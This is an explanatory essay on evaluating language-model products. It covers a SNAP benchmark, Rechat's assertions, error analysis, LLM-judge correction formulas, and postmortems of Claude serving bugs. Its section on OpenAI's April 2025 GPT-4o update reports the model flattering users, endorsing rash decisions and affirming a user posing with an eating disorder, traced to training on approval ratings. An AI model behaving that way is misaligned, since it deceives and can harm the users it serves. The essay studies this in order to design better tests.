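Guarino had years of experience with SNAP, the food stamp program, before he began testing AI on it. According to Propel's *Dave Guarino*, he co-founded GetCalFresh, a service that has helped millions of Californian households apply for SNAP, and has personally helped thousands of people with the program's rules. In early 2025 he was working at Propel, which makes products for people who receive SNAP. Some people told him that AI was useless or dangerous for this purpose, and others told him that ChatGPT would soon overtake anything he built. He wanted to settle the matter by testing.

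Guarino (2025), in *Building a SNAP LLM eval: part 1*, advises starting without code, by having an expert use many models and note what is "good", "meh" or "bad!" about their answers. He asked the models about income limits, what to do when a month's deposit doesn't arrive, and rules that differ between states. He also chose questions that a state agency and a lawyer for the applicant might answer differently. To speed this up, he built a small tool that sent one message to several models and showed their replies together in Slack.

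Guarino returned most often to the question of whether someone with $10,000 in the bank can get SNAP. Federal policy sets an asset limit of $2,750, or $4,250 for a household with an elderly or disabled member, but states may choose not to apply it. At the time only 13 still did, and in the rest savings mattered only in very limited circumstances. A model's answer could quote the federal limit accurately and still might lead an eligible person not to apply. He therefore accepted an answer as good only if it made clear that most applicants face no asset limit.

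Writing that judgment down as a test was harder than making it. He considered having code look for the word "eliminated" or for "BBCE", the abbreviation for the policy that lets states drop the limit. But the code would fail an answer saying most states no longer count savings and pass one saying the limit has not been eliminated. He also considered using an LLM judge.

In *Building a SNAP LLM eval: part 3*, published in April 2025, Guarino solved the problem by changing the question. Two tasks describe an applicant who lost a job two months ago, has no income and has $10,000 in the bank. The expected answer is NO in the task where the applicant lives in Texas, where every applicant faces an asset limit, and YES in the task where the applicant lives in California. The model may reply only YES, NO or REFUSE, so code can grade it. A model that always gives the same answer will fail at least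 one of the two tasks.

Some models gave the correct rule for only one of the two states. Gemini 2.5 Pro got California right, and OpenAI's o3 Mini and GPT-4o Mini got Texas right.

The new version is easy to grade, but it covers less than the conversation it came from. A real applicant may not mention a state, and a helpful assistant would then explain that the answer depends on the state. The published set includes the Texas and California tasks but not the open-ended question.

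### Twenty-five tasks in a spreadsheet

Guarino began the written set with facts, because a model that has the income limits wrong is unlikely to give good advice about appealing against a refusal. He then added tasks on differences between states, practical problems and plain language. They are all in a Google Sheet, which an open-source program called Promptfoo can read, so an expert who does not write code can add a row. Five of the 25 show how varied the grading rules are:

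| The user's question | Rule for a pass |
|---|---|
| What is the most a single person can get? | The answer contains "292" |
| Can I buy a rotisserie chicken? | The answer contains "NO" |
| I have a new job; when do I report the income? | The answer contains "C", for "It depends" |
| I was refused because of my income; what are all my options? | An LLM judge finds a mention of an appeal or fair hearing |
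| I got a letter saying I owe about $3,000; what should I do? | An LLM judge finds the answer readable at a sixth-grade level |

The rules have gaps. A model that chose the wrong letter in the third task and then mentioned California would pass, because "California" contains a capital C. Two of the 25 tasks have no expected answer, so they cannot separate a good model from a bad one. The first task goes out of date every October, when the benefit amount changes.

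Guarino describes the set as illustrative and asks other experts to extend it. GPT-4o Mini passed 48% of the tasks, o3 Mini 56%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 68% each, o1 76%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80% each. Each task counts for four percentage points, so o1 passed only one fewer than the two Gemini models.

Guarino says the order of the models matters more than the percentages, and he expects it to stay much the same as he adds tasks. His earlier results give some reason to doubt that it will. In *Building a SNAP LLM eval: part 2*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed about 73% of a small set of factual questions, while an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash passed about 45%. On the later set, which had more varied tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash was ahead. Guarino had warned that the factual set was not representative. The change of order shows how much a ranking can depend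 on which questions the evaluator writes.

A day after Guarino published the tasks, Willison ran them on his own computer. *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals* (Willison, 2025) reports 78 passes, 47 failures and 50 errors, an overall pass rate of 44.57%. A setup mistake caused the errors and lowered that rate. Willison had entered his Google API key under the wrong name, so neither Google model ran. The other five models passed 78 of 125 tasks, and Guarino's percentages for the same five work out to 79 passes. Someone outside Propel had come within one pass of the original result in a few minutes, although individual answers may have changed between the two runs.

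### What had to be written down

Willison's prompt is easier to reuse than his judgment. In his captions, he regularly mentions whether the frame has the right shape, whether the feet touch the pedals and whether there is a leg on each side of the bicycle. These points come close to a list of criteria, but he has not said how much each one counts, or whether a good detail such as a hat can make up for a bent frame. Castillo had to replace that judgment with three ratings and a rule for combining them before he could compare 1,008 drawings.

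Guarino's tasks include more of his own judgment than the pelican prompt does, because each one combines a person's circumstances with an answer he considers right. The results also help a team make decisions. In February 2025 most models gave the previous year's income limits, and the remedy was to supply the current figures along with the user's question. A team that sees this failure knows what to change, unlike the developers who could not say what they would do about a groundedness score of 0.5. Propel could also use the results to choose a model, or to send simple questions to a cheaper one. The pelican test is useful for choosing a model for drawings, and perhaps for deciding which new release to examine more closely.

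The right answer for one purpose can be wrong for another. Guarino separates a public benchmark of SNAP knowledge from the eval for Propel's own product, and he treats refusals differently in each. A general chatbot may be right to decline a risky question. An assistant built for SNAP clients should lose more marks for declining, because the client may then spend an hour on hold with the state agency.

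The three posts give an order of work that people in other fields, such as health care, housing and legal help, which Guarino suggests, can copy: use the models, take notes, test the facts, automate, and only then bring in an LLM judge. He also reads longer answers to the questions a model fails, to find out why it failed and what to test next. He says little about how to choose tasks that reflect what users ask, beyond drawing on his own knowledge and the problems people describe on a Reddit forum. He comes closest to a standard for release when he says that if a hypothetical system answered 99 of 100 policy questions correctly, he might trust it with most of what users ask.

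To make such work easier, Willison released a tool called smevals in July 2026 with Jesse Vincent's research lab, Prime Radiant. In *smevals*, Willison (2026) gives the pelican prompt as an example of a task. A config is the model being tested plus any settings, such as a system prompt. A run records one config's attempt at one task, and a grader then applies a series of checks to that run. Because the tool stores runs separately from grades, a user can change the checks without paying for new answers. If Castillo's 1,008 drawings were stored this way, someone could try a second judge on all of them.

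Willison spent more time on this vocabulary than on any other part of the project. It requires users to specify details that are easy to leave vague when testing by hand, such as which settings produced a drawing. Users still have to decide what a good answer is. The example Willison published with the tool is a haiku eval that checks only whether the model replies with exactly three non-empty lines, so text that isn't a haiku can pass.

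## A real-estate assistant: deriving tests from a product's own failures

Guarino knew the rules of food assistance before he wrote his first task, so he could work out what a good answer was. The software company Rechat had a harder job testing Lucy, its assistant for estate agents, because nobody could foresee all the ways Lucy would go wrong. Rechat kept adding tests as Lucy made new mistakes. Hamel Husain, a consultant on Lucy, described the case in March 2024 in *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, the tutorial that Willison recommended that month.

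Estate agents use Rechat's software to manage contracts, search property listings, produce marketing material and arrange appointments. Lucy, the software's assistant, lets them type a request instead of clicking through menus. The team improved Lucy quickly at first by editing its prompts, but progress stalled as Lucy took on more tasks, and fixing one failure tended to cause others. The prompts had grown long and unwieldy as the team tried to cover many special cases. The team had little beyond informal impressions to judge how well Lucy handled each task, so it could easily miss failures that a new instruction caused elsewhere.

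### Three levels of testing

Husain's remedy was to test at three levels and to run the more expensive ones less often. Assertions are small pieces of code that each check one fact about an output, and he often runs them after every code change. People and LLM judges review transcripts on a fixed schedule. Live experiments (A/B tests) cost the most, and he reserves them for significant changes, usually to a mature product.

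To write assertions, the team split Lucy's work into features and each feature into scenarios. One feature finds listings. An estate agent might ask for homes in San Jose with more than three bedrooms for under $2 million. The model turns the request into a database search, and code counts the results:

| Scenario | Listings the search must return |
|---|---|
| One listing matches the request | exactly 1 |
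| Several listings match | more than 1 |
| No listing matches | 0 |

Husain calls this a simplified example, and only counting the results would miss some errors. If the model dropped the price limit, the search could still return several homes and pass the second test. A stricter assertion would compare the results with the listings that should match.

Other assertions apply to every feature. The records that Lucy retrieves contain long internal IDs, and the prompt includes an instruction not to show them to users. A short piece of code searches each reply for text that matches the pattern of these IDs. Rechat has hundreds of these tests.

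Rechat had a language model write pairs of requests to test the feature that manages contacts. The first request asks Lucy to create a contact, such as Emily Johnson with her phone number, and the second asks for that number. If the database doesn't return exactly one contact, Lucy has failed either to create the record or to find it. The pairs need checking, because a flawed one could fail even if Lucy did nothing wrong. This could happen with a test modelled on the sample pair in Rechat's prompt, which asks Lucy to create a contact called John and then asks for the email address of John Smith.

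Assertions can't check whether a reply was clear or suited the client, so people also had to read transcripts. Husain's team built a viewer that showed each conversation alongside the feature and scenario being tested, with links to the customer records. Reviewers could correct Lucy's final output in the viewer, and the team kept the corrected examples to train the model further.

According to Husain, this training resolved many failures that changes to the prompt could not. He shows a chart of how often one error occurred before and after a fix. But he gives no overall figure for Lucy's improvement, and he advises companies on such work for a living, so the case explains the method well but is weak evidence of how much it helps.

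### Error analysis, step by step

The 2024 tutorial urges readers to study their transcripts but gives little detail on how to turn what they find into tests. Husain and Shreya Shankar have since published a procedure on hamel.dev, based on questions from the more than 5,000 engineers and product managers they have taught.

A team begins with about 100 varied transcripts. One person who knows the users well reads at least 30 of them and writes free-form notes on whatever went wrong. Husain and Shankar want this first pass done without a model because its early guesses can bias the reader, who may then miss failures that only someone familiar with the product would recognise.

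The note should describe the first failure in the transcript, because it may cause later ones. The podcast How I AI gives an example from Nurture Boss, whose assistant answers questions about renting apartments. One person wrote, "Hello there. What's up to four month rent?" The assistant took this as a question about special offers, when it should have asked what the person meant.

Husain and Shankar tell reviewers to record anything that makes the product less useful, even if the model isn't to blame. If a support agent says that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reviewer should write that down, although the agent may have no way to fetch one. Reviewers should look for causes later, when the team knows which problems matter most.

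Next, the team sorts the notes into kinds of failure. A language model can suggest groups, but a person has to check them. The model might group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as login problems, although they need different fixes.

The team then counts the failures in each group. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) reports that three kinds accounted for more than 60% of all problems at Nurture Boss: awkward conversation, failure to hand over to a person, and trouble with rescheduling. The assistant got the date wrong in 66% of requests like one for a tour "two weeks from now". The team sorted the date errors into types, wrote tests for them and raised the success rate from 33% to 95%. Husain doesn't say how many requests these percentages cover, or whether the team measured the improvement on requests it hadn't used while making the fixes.

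Many failures arise because nobody told the model what the team wanted, such as short answers, and adding a sentence to the prompt may fix them. Husain and Shankar advise fixing these obvious problems first and writing graders mainly for failures that persist. An LLM judge needs more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance, so it is worth building only for a problem the team expects to work on repeatedly. In *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, Husain and Shankar (2026) complain that eval software often steers teams toward generic scores and full automation before they have looked at their data.

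A team can stop reading when more transcripts reveal no new kinds of failure and don't change the existing groups, though Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100. That is enough to find common problems but may not be enough for rare ones. In a random sample of 100, a failure that affects 3% of conversations has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but one that affects 1% has only a 63% chance.

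To find a rare but serious failure, a team can search for likely signs of it, such as unusually long conversations or repeated attempts. The team can't use these transcripts to estimate how common the failure is, because it picked them for looking suspicious. Husain and Shankar keep some random transcripts in every batch, partly to catch failures that nobody thought to search for. They repeat the analysis after significant changes to the product, typically every two to four weeks, and read 10 to 20 transcripts a week in between.

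Husain and Shankar report spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their projects, a figure Willison quoted in 2025 when he recommended an early version of their advice. This share includes work many teams would call debugging. Husain and Shankar are also consultants whom companies hire to work on evaluation, so an ordinary team might spend less.

### From a count to a repair

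Error analysis helps close the results-actionability gap. A team that starts from transcripts has already seen the failure it decides to measure, unlike the team with a groundedness score of 0.5, which chose its measure first. If the largest group of notes is about misunderstood relative dates, the team can give the model today's date or calculate dates in code, then run a few dozen requests that contain relative dates to see whether the change worked.

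But the groups describe symptoms, and a symptom can have several causes. For products that work in steps, Husain and Shankar suggest a table that shows, for each failed transcript, the last step that succeeded and the first that failed. In their example, 12 failures occur between writing a database query and running it, but only 2 between choosing a tool and planning a calendar entry.

Error analysis doesn't determine how many failures are acceptable, but people can discuss that more easily when looking at 20 customers who received the wrong date than when looking at an average.

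### Invented requests

A new product has no transcripts to analyse. Husain and Shankar suggest having a language model invent user requests, running them through the real system and studying the results in the same way. They advise the team to decide first how requests can differ, because a model simply asked for test questions tends to produce generic and repetitive ones. For Lucy, Husain varied the feature, the scenario and the type of client. With four values of each, there are 64 combinations, such as a property search with several matches for a first-time buyer.

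In the general procedure, someone writes 20 combinations by hand and a model adds more. In a separate step, the model turns each combination into a request. For the first-time buyer, it wrote a request for a three-bedroom home under $500,000 in the Riverside area, close to parks because the family has young children.

The team then has to check that each request produces the intended scenario, since a request meant to return no listings is useless if the database contains a match. Rechat kept a test database of listings for this purpose. Husain also warns against using the model to generate the expected answers, because the tests could reflect its biases and limitations.

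Invented requests can't show how often a failure occurs in real use. Husain and Shankar consider them unreliable for specialised documents such as medical records, for languages in which models are weak, and for groups of people whom models may misrepresent. Even ordinary users can be hard to imitate. The requests in Husain's examples are clear and correctly spelled, but the person who asked Nurture Boss about "up to four month rent" wrote an ambiguous request. The team should compare its invented requests with real ones as soon as real ones are available.

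### Criteria that change during grading

Reading outputs can change a person's idea of what a good output is. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied this with EvalGen, a tool that helps people write graders. A language model suggests criteria, which the user can edit. It then writes several candidate graders for each criterion, some in code and some as prompts for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the grader that best matches those marks.

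Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each and thought aloud as they worked. The researchers gave them 100 tweets and a prompt that told GPT-3.5 Turbo to list up to three well-known people or things from each tweet, excluding hashtags. Three participants changed the prompt, and one of them switched to a different task.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every item on the list to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most items. The researchers call such changes criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out some of those criteria by grading.

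Some participants could not get a grader to check what they meant. Two wanted to ban hashtags, and EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the # character. This suited one, who was happy for the model to list "Nike" when a tweet contained "#Nike". The other wanted Nike left off the list in that case, and further grading could not help because every candidate grader had the same fault. The nine participants rated how well the graders matched their marks at an average of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

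Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria. Participants were adapting them to the model's outputs, which would change with a new model or prompt. The study is too short to confirm this. Most participants were working on a task the researchers had chosen, so some of the changes in their criteria may have come from getting to know the task.

But Husain saw something similar in Phillip Carter, an expert at the software company Honeycomb who was grading database queries that a model had written for the company's product. Carter realised from the model's explanations that he had judged certain unusual cases inconsistently.

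A team that writes a detailed rubric, or set of grading criteria, before it has seen any outputs will therefore probably have to revise it. Husain and Shankar advise waiting, because reviewers who focus on a rubric can overlook problems it doesn't list. For example, a support agent might follow company policy by passing refund requests to staff, and the team might learn only from reading the conversations how much this frustrates customers.

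Husain and Shankar also advise against writing graders before building a feature, which seems to contradict Amanda Askell's advice to write the tests before the prompt. They make an exception for requirements a team can state exactly, such as a ban on mentioning competitors. A team can write tests for those requirements first and add others after reading some outputs.

When the rubric changes, the team has to regrade its old examples, or the labels will follow two different standards. It should also write down why it made the change. For example, a colleague who sees only the relaxed rule about proper nouns can't tell whether the participants found a more sensible criterion or lowered their standards to suit the model.

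### Checking an LLM judge against a person

Inconsistent labels do particular harm when a team uses them to check an LLM judge. In *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, Husain (2026) lists unverified judges among the common mistakes and says that most teams ask a model to rate outputs, start using it and trust its ratings without checking them.

Early on, Husain sent Carter a spreadsheet every few days with a model's outputs and the judge's verdict and critique of each. Carter added his own verdicts and critiques for 25 to 50 outputs at a time, and Husain revised the judge's prompt until the judge agreed with Carter often enough.

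The current advice on hamel.dev is stricter. Each judge should look for only one kind of failure, and an expert should label 100 to 200 outputs as passing or failing on that point. The team can put 10–20% of them into the judge's prompt as examples. The team uses another 40–45% to improve the prompt by studying where the judge and expert disagree, and keeps the rest for a final test, because a prompt adjusted to one set of outputs may do worse on others.

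Husain and Shankar recommend having at least 30 passes and 30 failures in each of the two larger sets, where possible. With their proportions, that takes at least 134 labels, so a team that stops at 100 won't have enough.

Failures can be hard to collect when a product usually works. Yan (2025), in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, aims for 50 to 100 failures among more than 200 labels and gets some of those failures by running weaker models. He objects to asking a strong model to make mistakes on purpose, because these mistakes tend to be more exaggerated or more subtle than those in real use.

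How often the judge and the expert agree can be misleading. If 95 of 100 outputs are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 95% of the time and catches no failures. A team needs to measure both sensitivity, the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of bad outputs that it fails.

Shankar and colleagues measured the sensitivity and specificity of EvalGen's graders, under other names. In one test, the graders judged information that a model had extracted from 84 calls between doctors and patients. They passed 90% of the good outputs but failed only 33% of the bad ones. In a test on 100 product descriptions, they passed 61% of the good outputs and failed 73% of the bad ones.

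### Correcting the pass rate

With both figures, a team can estimate what the pass rate would have been if the judge had made no mistakes. Suppose a judge passes 70% of an assistant's replies, and its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity 0.70. It passes 95% of the good replies and wrongly passes 30% of the bad ones, so:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

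Solving this for the true pass rate gives:

true pass rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.62

So only about 62% of the replies are good. As a check, if 615 of 1,000 replies are good and 385 are bad, the judge passes about 585 of the good ones and 115 of the bad ones, for a total of 700.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *judgy*, a small Python library from Husain and Shankar's course, applies it to lists of human and judge verdicts.

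On hamel.dev, "positive" means an error is present, so the true positive rate there is the specificity in this formula. Anyone who swapped the two figures in the example when calculating by hand would get a pass rate of 100%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge overstates low pass rates and understates high ones. The judge in the example switches from overstating to understating at a true pass rate of about 86%. If its error rates stay the same, a 10-point rise in the true rate appears as a rise of only 6.5 points.

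### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The team has estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels, so the 62% is uncertain too. Lee and colleagues give this approximation for its variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m_bad + t² × g(1 − g)/m_good] / (g + b − 1)²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n outputs, t is the corrected pass rate, g is the sensitivity measured on m_good good outputs, and b is the specificity measured on m_bad bad ones. With 1,000 replies and 50 labels of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 72%. The uncorrected 70% would look more precise, with a margin of only 3 points, but it is wrong.

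Having the judge grade more replies would hardly narrow the margin, which would still be about 9 points even with an unlimited number. The team would need roughly 360 labels to bring it down to 5. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled cases for each of the two conditions it compared, and the corrected difference between them was too uncertain to rule out no difference.

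An expert who graded 100 random replies without any judge would also get a margin of about 10 points. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods for seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With the same number of human labels, human grading alone was more precise in all seven cases. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, a GPT-4.1-mini judge did well enough to make the corrected method more precise.

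A team may gain little from using a judge for a single measurement. The benefit comes from reusing the judge on later versions of the product without collecting new labels, which works only if the judge's error rates stay the same.

They can stay the same even if the share of good outputs changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the share of good cases among its labels between 30% and 70%, and the average error of the corrected estimate stayed below 0.7 points. A team can therefore collect extra failures for its labelled set, as Yan suggests, without that alone distorting the result.

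The same experiments also show that the formula becomes useless when the judge does little better than guessing. Its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The denominator averaged 0.41 when the judge predicted which of two chat answers people preferred, but only 0.05 when the judge assessed whether code was correct. Dividing by 0.05 multiplies any error in the numerator by 20.

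The most serious problem arises when a judge grades one model's outputs more accurately than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but a judge based on Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. When Fiedler corrected both scores using the same sensitivity and specificity for the judge, the estimate got worse. It put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that ruled out a Gemma lead.

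The judge had been much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The denominator in the correction was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Correcting the two models separately avoided the false certainty, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts with the pass rate from human labels on a sample of one model's outputs. It then adjusts that rate by part of the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the outputs and its pass rate on the sample. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, so with a very poor judge the result depends almost entirely on the human labels. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, though by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

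Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model, reporting both of its rates with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when they are poor. If Rechat replaced the model behind Lucy, it would need to label some of the new model's replies before comparing the two versions. Yan's use of weaker models carries a similar risk, because a judge may catch their blunders more easily than the mistakes of the model customers use.

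These corrections all treat the human labels as the truth. Yan reports that people who have looked at hundreds of outputs can miss up to half the defects, and that graders often agree only slightly more than chance would predict. Husain and Shankar prefer to put one expert in charge of the labels, which avoids conflicts between graders, but that expert can still get tired or change criteria halfway through. A corrected pass rate of 62% therefore estimates the share of outputs this expert would pass under the current criteria.

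## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025: when the tests miss the fault

An expert's labels can show how often an LLM judge misses a kind of failure the team has already identified, but they don't help with a failure that nobody is scoring. In April 2025 OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in several ways and got good results. It then released the new version, which was so sycophantic that OpenAI had to withdraw it within days.

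OpenAI explained the episode twice, first briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length, on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means flattering users or agreeing with them when an honest answer would serve them better. Willison (2025) had found the first account "relatively thin". In a blog post with the same title as the second, he compared that account to a good report on a service outage, except that the bug was in the model's personality.

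### From Thursday to Monday

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and made no special announcement. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

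Besides complimenting users excessively, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT gave affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

### How training came to favour flattery

OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

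The April update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose there are only two signals:

total reward = main weight × main score + approval weight × approval score

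A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

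### What the checks could detect

OpenAI ran four main kinds of check before releasing an update like this one:

| Check | Result in April | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evals of maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | No rule for weighing an impression against good scores |
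| Safety evals | Not reported in detail | Those that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Users may approve of flattery |

The missing sycophancy eval is the clearest gap because OpenAI knew about the problem. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying related subjects, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A list linking tests to written requirements, like the one a participant described to van der Maden and colleagues, would have shown that the rule against sycophancy had no test.

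The A/B test had a subtler flaw, because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the flattery raises the model's score in a test based on such ratings. The test could still have shown that users disliked the model, but a good result was poor evidence that the model wasn't flattering them. In its first account, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may like a reply that supports a rash decision but regret the decision a month later.

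The safety evals mostly tested whether a malicious user could get dangerous help from the model, but flattery can harm users who have no bad intentions. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It measured hallucination (made-up statements) and deception too, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

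OpenAI's experts spent considerable time talking to each new model before launch. In April some of them worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on these impressions. It released the model because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

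The decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. OpenAI does not say how often testers had similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about most of them, their warning in April carried little information. Giving every tester a veto would let one person block a useful improvement over a matter of taste.

However, OpenAI could have delayed the model for a few days instead of either releasing or abandoning it. A delay would have done little harm compared with exposing hundreds of millions of people to a serious fault. In that time, the testers could have picked out the replies that bothered them, and colleagues could have compared the old and new models on the same prompts without knowing which was which.

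The colleagues would have needed a precise question, such as whether the reply endorsed a claim or plan that it should have challenged. If asked only which reply was better, they might have preferred the flattering one, as the A/B users apparently did. OpenAI could then have weighed the number of unwarranted endorsements against its other results, and the prompts could have become the first tasks in a sycophancy eval.

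A team can write a rule for such conflicts before it has any results. The rule would state who can pause a release, how long the pause lasts and what evidence ends it. Someone senior could still overrule the testers, but would have to record why. If a fault then emerged, the team could check whether the reasoning was bad or the evidence was missing.

### What OpenAI promised

When OpenAI published its second account, it was already adding sycophancy evals to its release process. It also committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or based on impressions. This commitment directly addresses the April mistake, but it leaves open how strong an impression must be to justify blocking a launch.

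The other promises were broader. OpenAI said it would give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evals and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec. In some cases it would let volunteers try a model early and comment on it. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had also said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

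OpenAI gave no dates for most of these plans, and outsiders can verify only some of them. They can read the release notes and see whether volunteers are testing a model, but they usually don't hear about launches that OpenAI has blocked. As a result, they can't tell from its releases alone whether testers' doubts have ever stopped a launch.

OpenAI also didn't describe its new sycophancy evals in the post. A small team could start with pairs of prompts, much as Guarino paired an applicant in Texas with one in California. In one prompt, the user asks for an opinion on "my business plan"; in the other, the user says the same plan came from a stranger. If the model rates the plan markedly higher when the user claims to have written it, something other than the plan's quality is affecting the answer. In another kind of task, the user asks a factual question and then objects to the correct answer,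 and the grader counts how often the model changes its answer.

Both designs compare replies under different conditions. A judge shown only one reply at a time might mistake flattery for warmth, as a user might.

### Claude in August and September 2025

A suite can also miss a fault in the software that runs a model. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began reporting worse and less consistent answers. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, McAllister (2025) traced the decline to three bugs that overlapped in time.

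The first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. From 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers then increased the share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. The third was a compiler error in the step where the model chooses its next token, a word or piece of a word. It sometimes removed the most probable token from the list of candidates.

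Simple arithmetic explains why an average score may hardly register such a fault:

expected drop in pass rate = share of trials that trigger the fault × added chance of failure in those trials

If Anthropic had run 1,000 tasks through the live service in early August, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all eight had failed, the pass rate would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points. The second factor was probably small too, because, as McAllister explains, Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that ran on a correctly configured server would not have triggered the routing bug.

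Because the routing was "sticky", once a request had gone to the wrong server, the next messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. A fault that was rare overall could therefore spoil one person's whole session. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic did not quickly find the cause from their complaints. The bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, and when complaints rose on 29 August, no one immediately connected them to that day's traffic change. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, an obstacle that developers at Microsoft had also described.

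Anthropic developed evals that better separate working versions of its software from broken ones, and said it would run quality evals continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a deployment check for unexpected characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by "the apparent absence of unit tests" and thought Anthropic was relying too heavily on evals.

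Hearn's objection is strongest for the compiler bug. Code can check exactly whether the most probable token is still on the list, without grading any prose. But the bug appeared only in certain configurations and could vanish when engineers switched on debugging tools, so a unit test would have had to reproduce the right conditions. Anthropic eventually replaced the fast, approximate method of selecting tokens with an exact one.

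### Claude Code in March and April 2026

A second series of complaints concerned Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the product, which also affected two related products but left the underlying service for developers untouched:

| Change | In effect | Effect on the product | Why testing did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent | Evals showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted for greater speed |
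| Old reasoning deleted from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | A bug appeared only after a long pause |
| Limits on the length of messages added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Lower coding quality | The evals Anthropic ran showed no decline |

In the first case, the evals did detect a loss of quality. Anthropic judged that shorter waits were worth it, but enough users disagreed that the company reversed the decision. Adding coding tasks would not have shown how much quality users would give up for speed. To find that out, Anthropic had to ask them or try the change on a few of them first.

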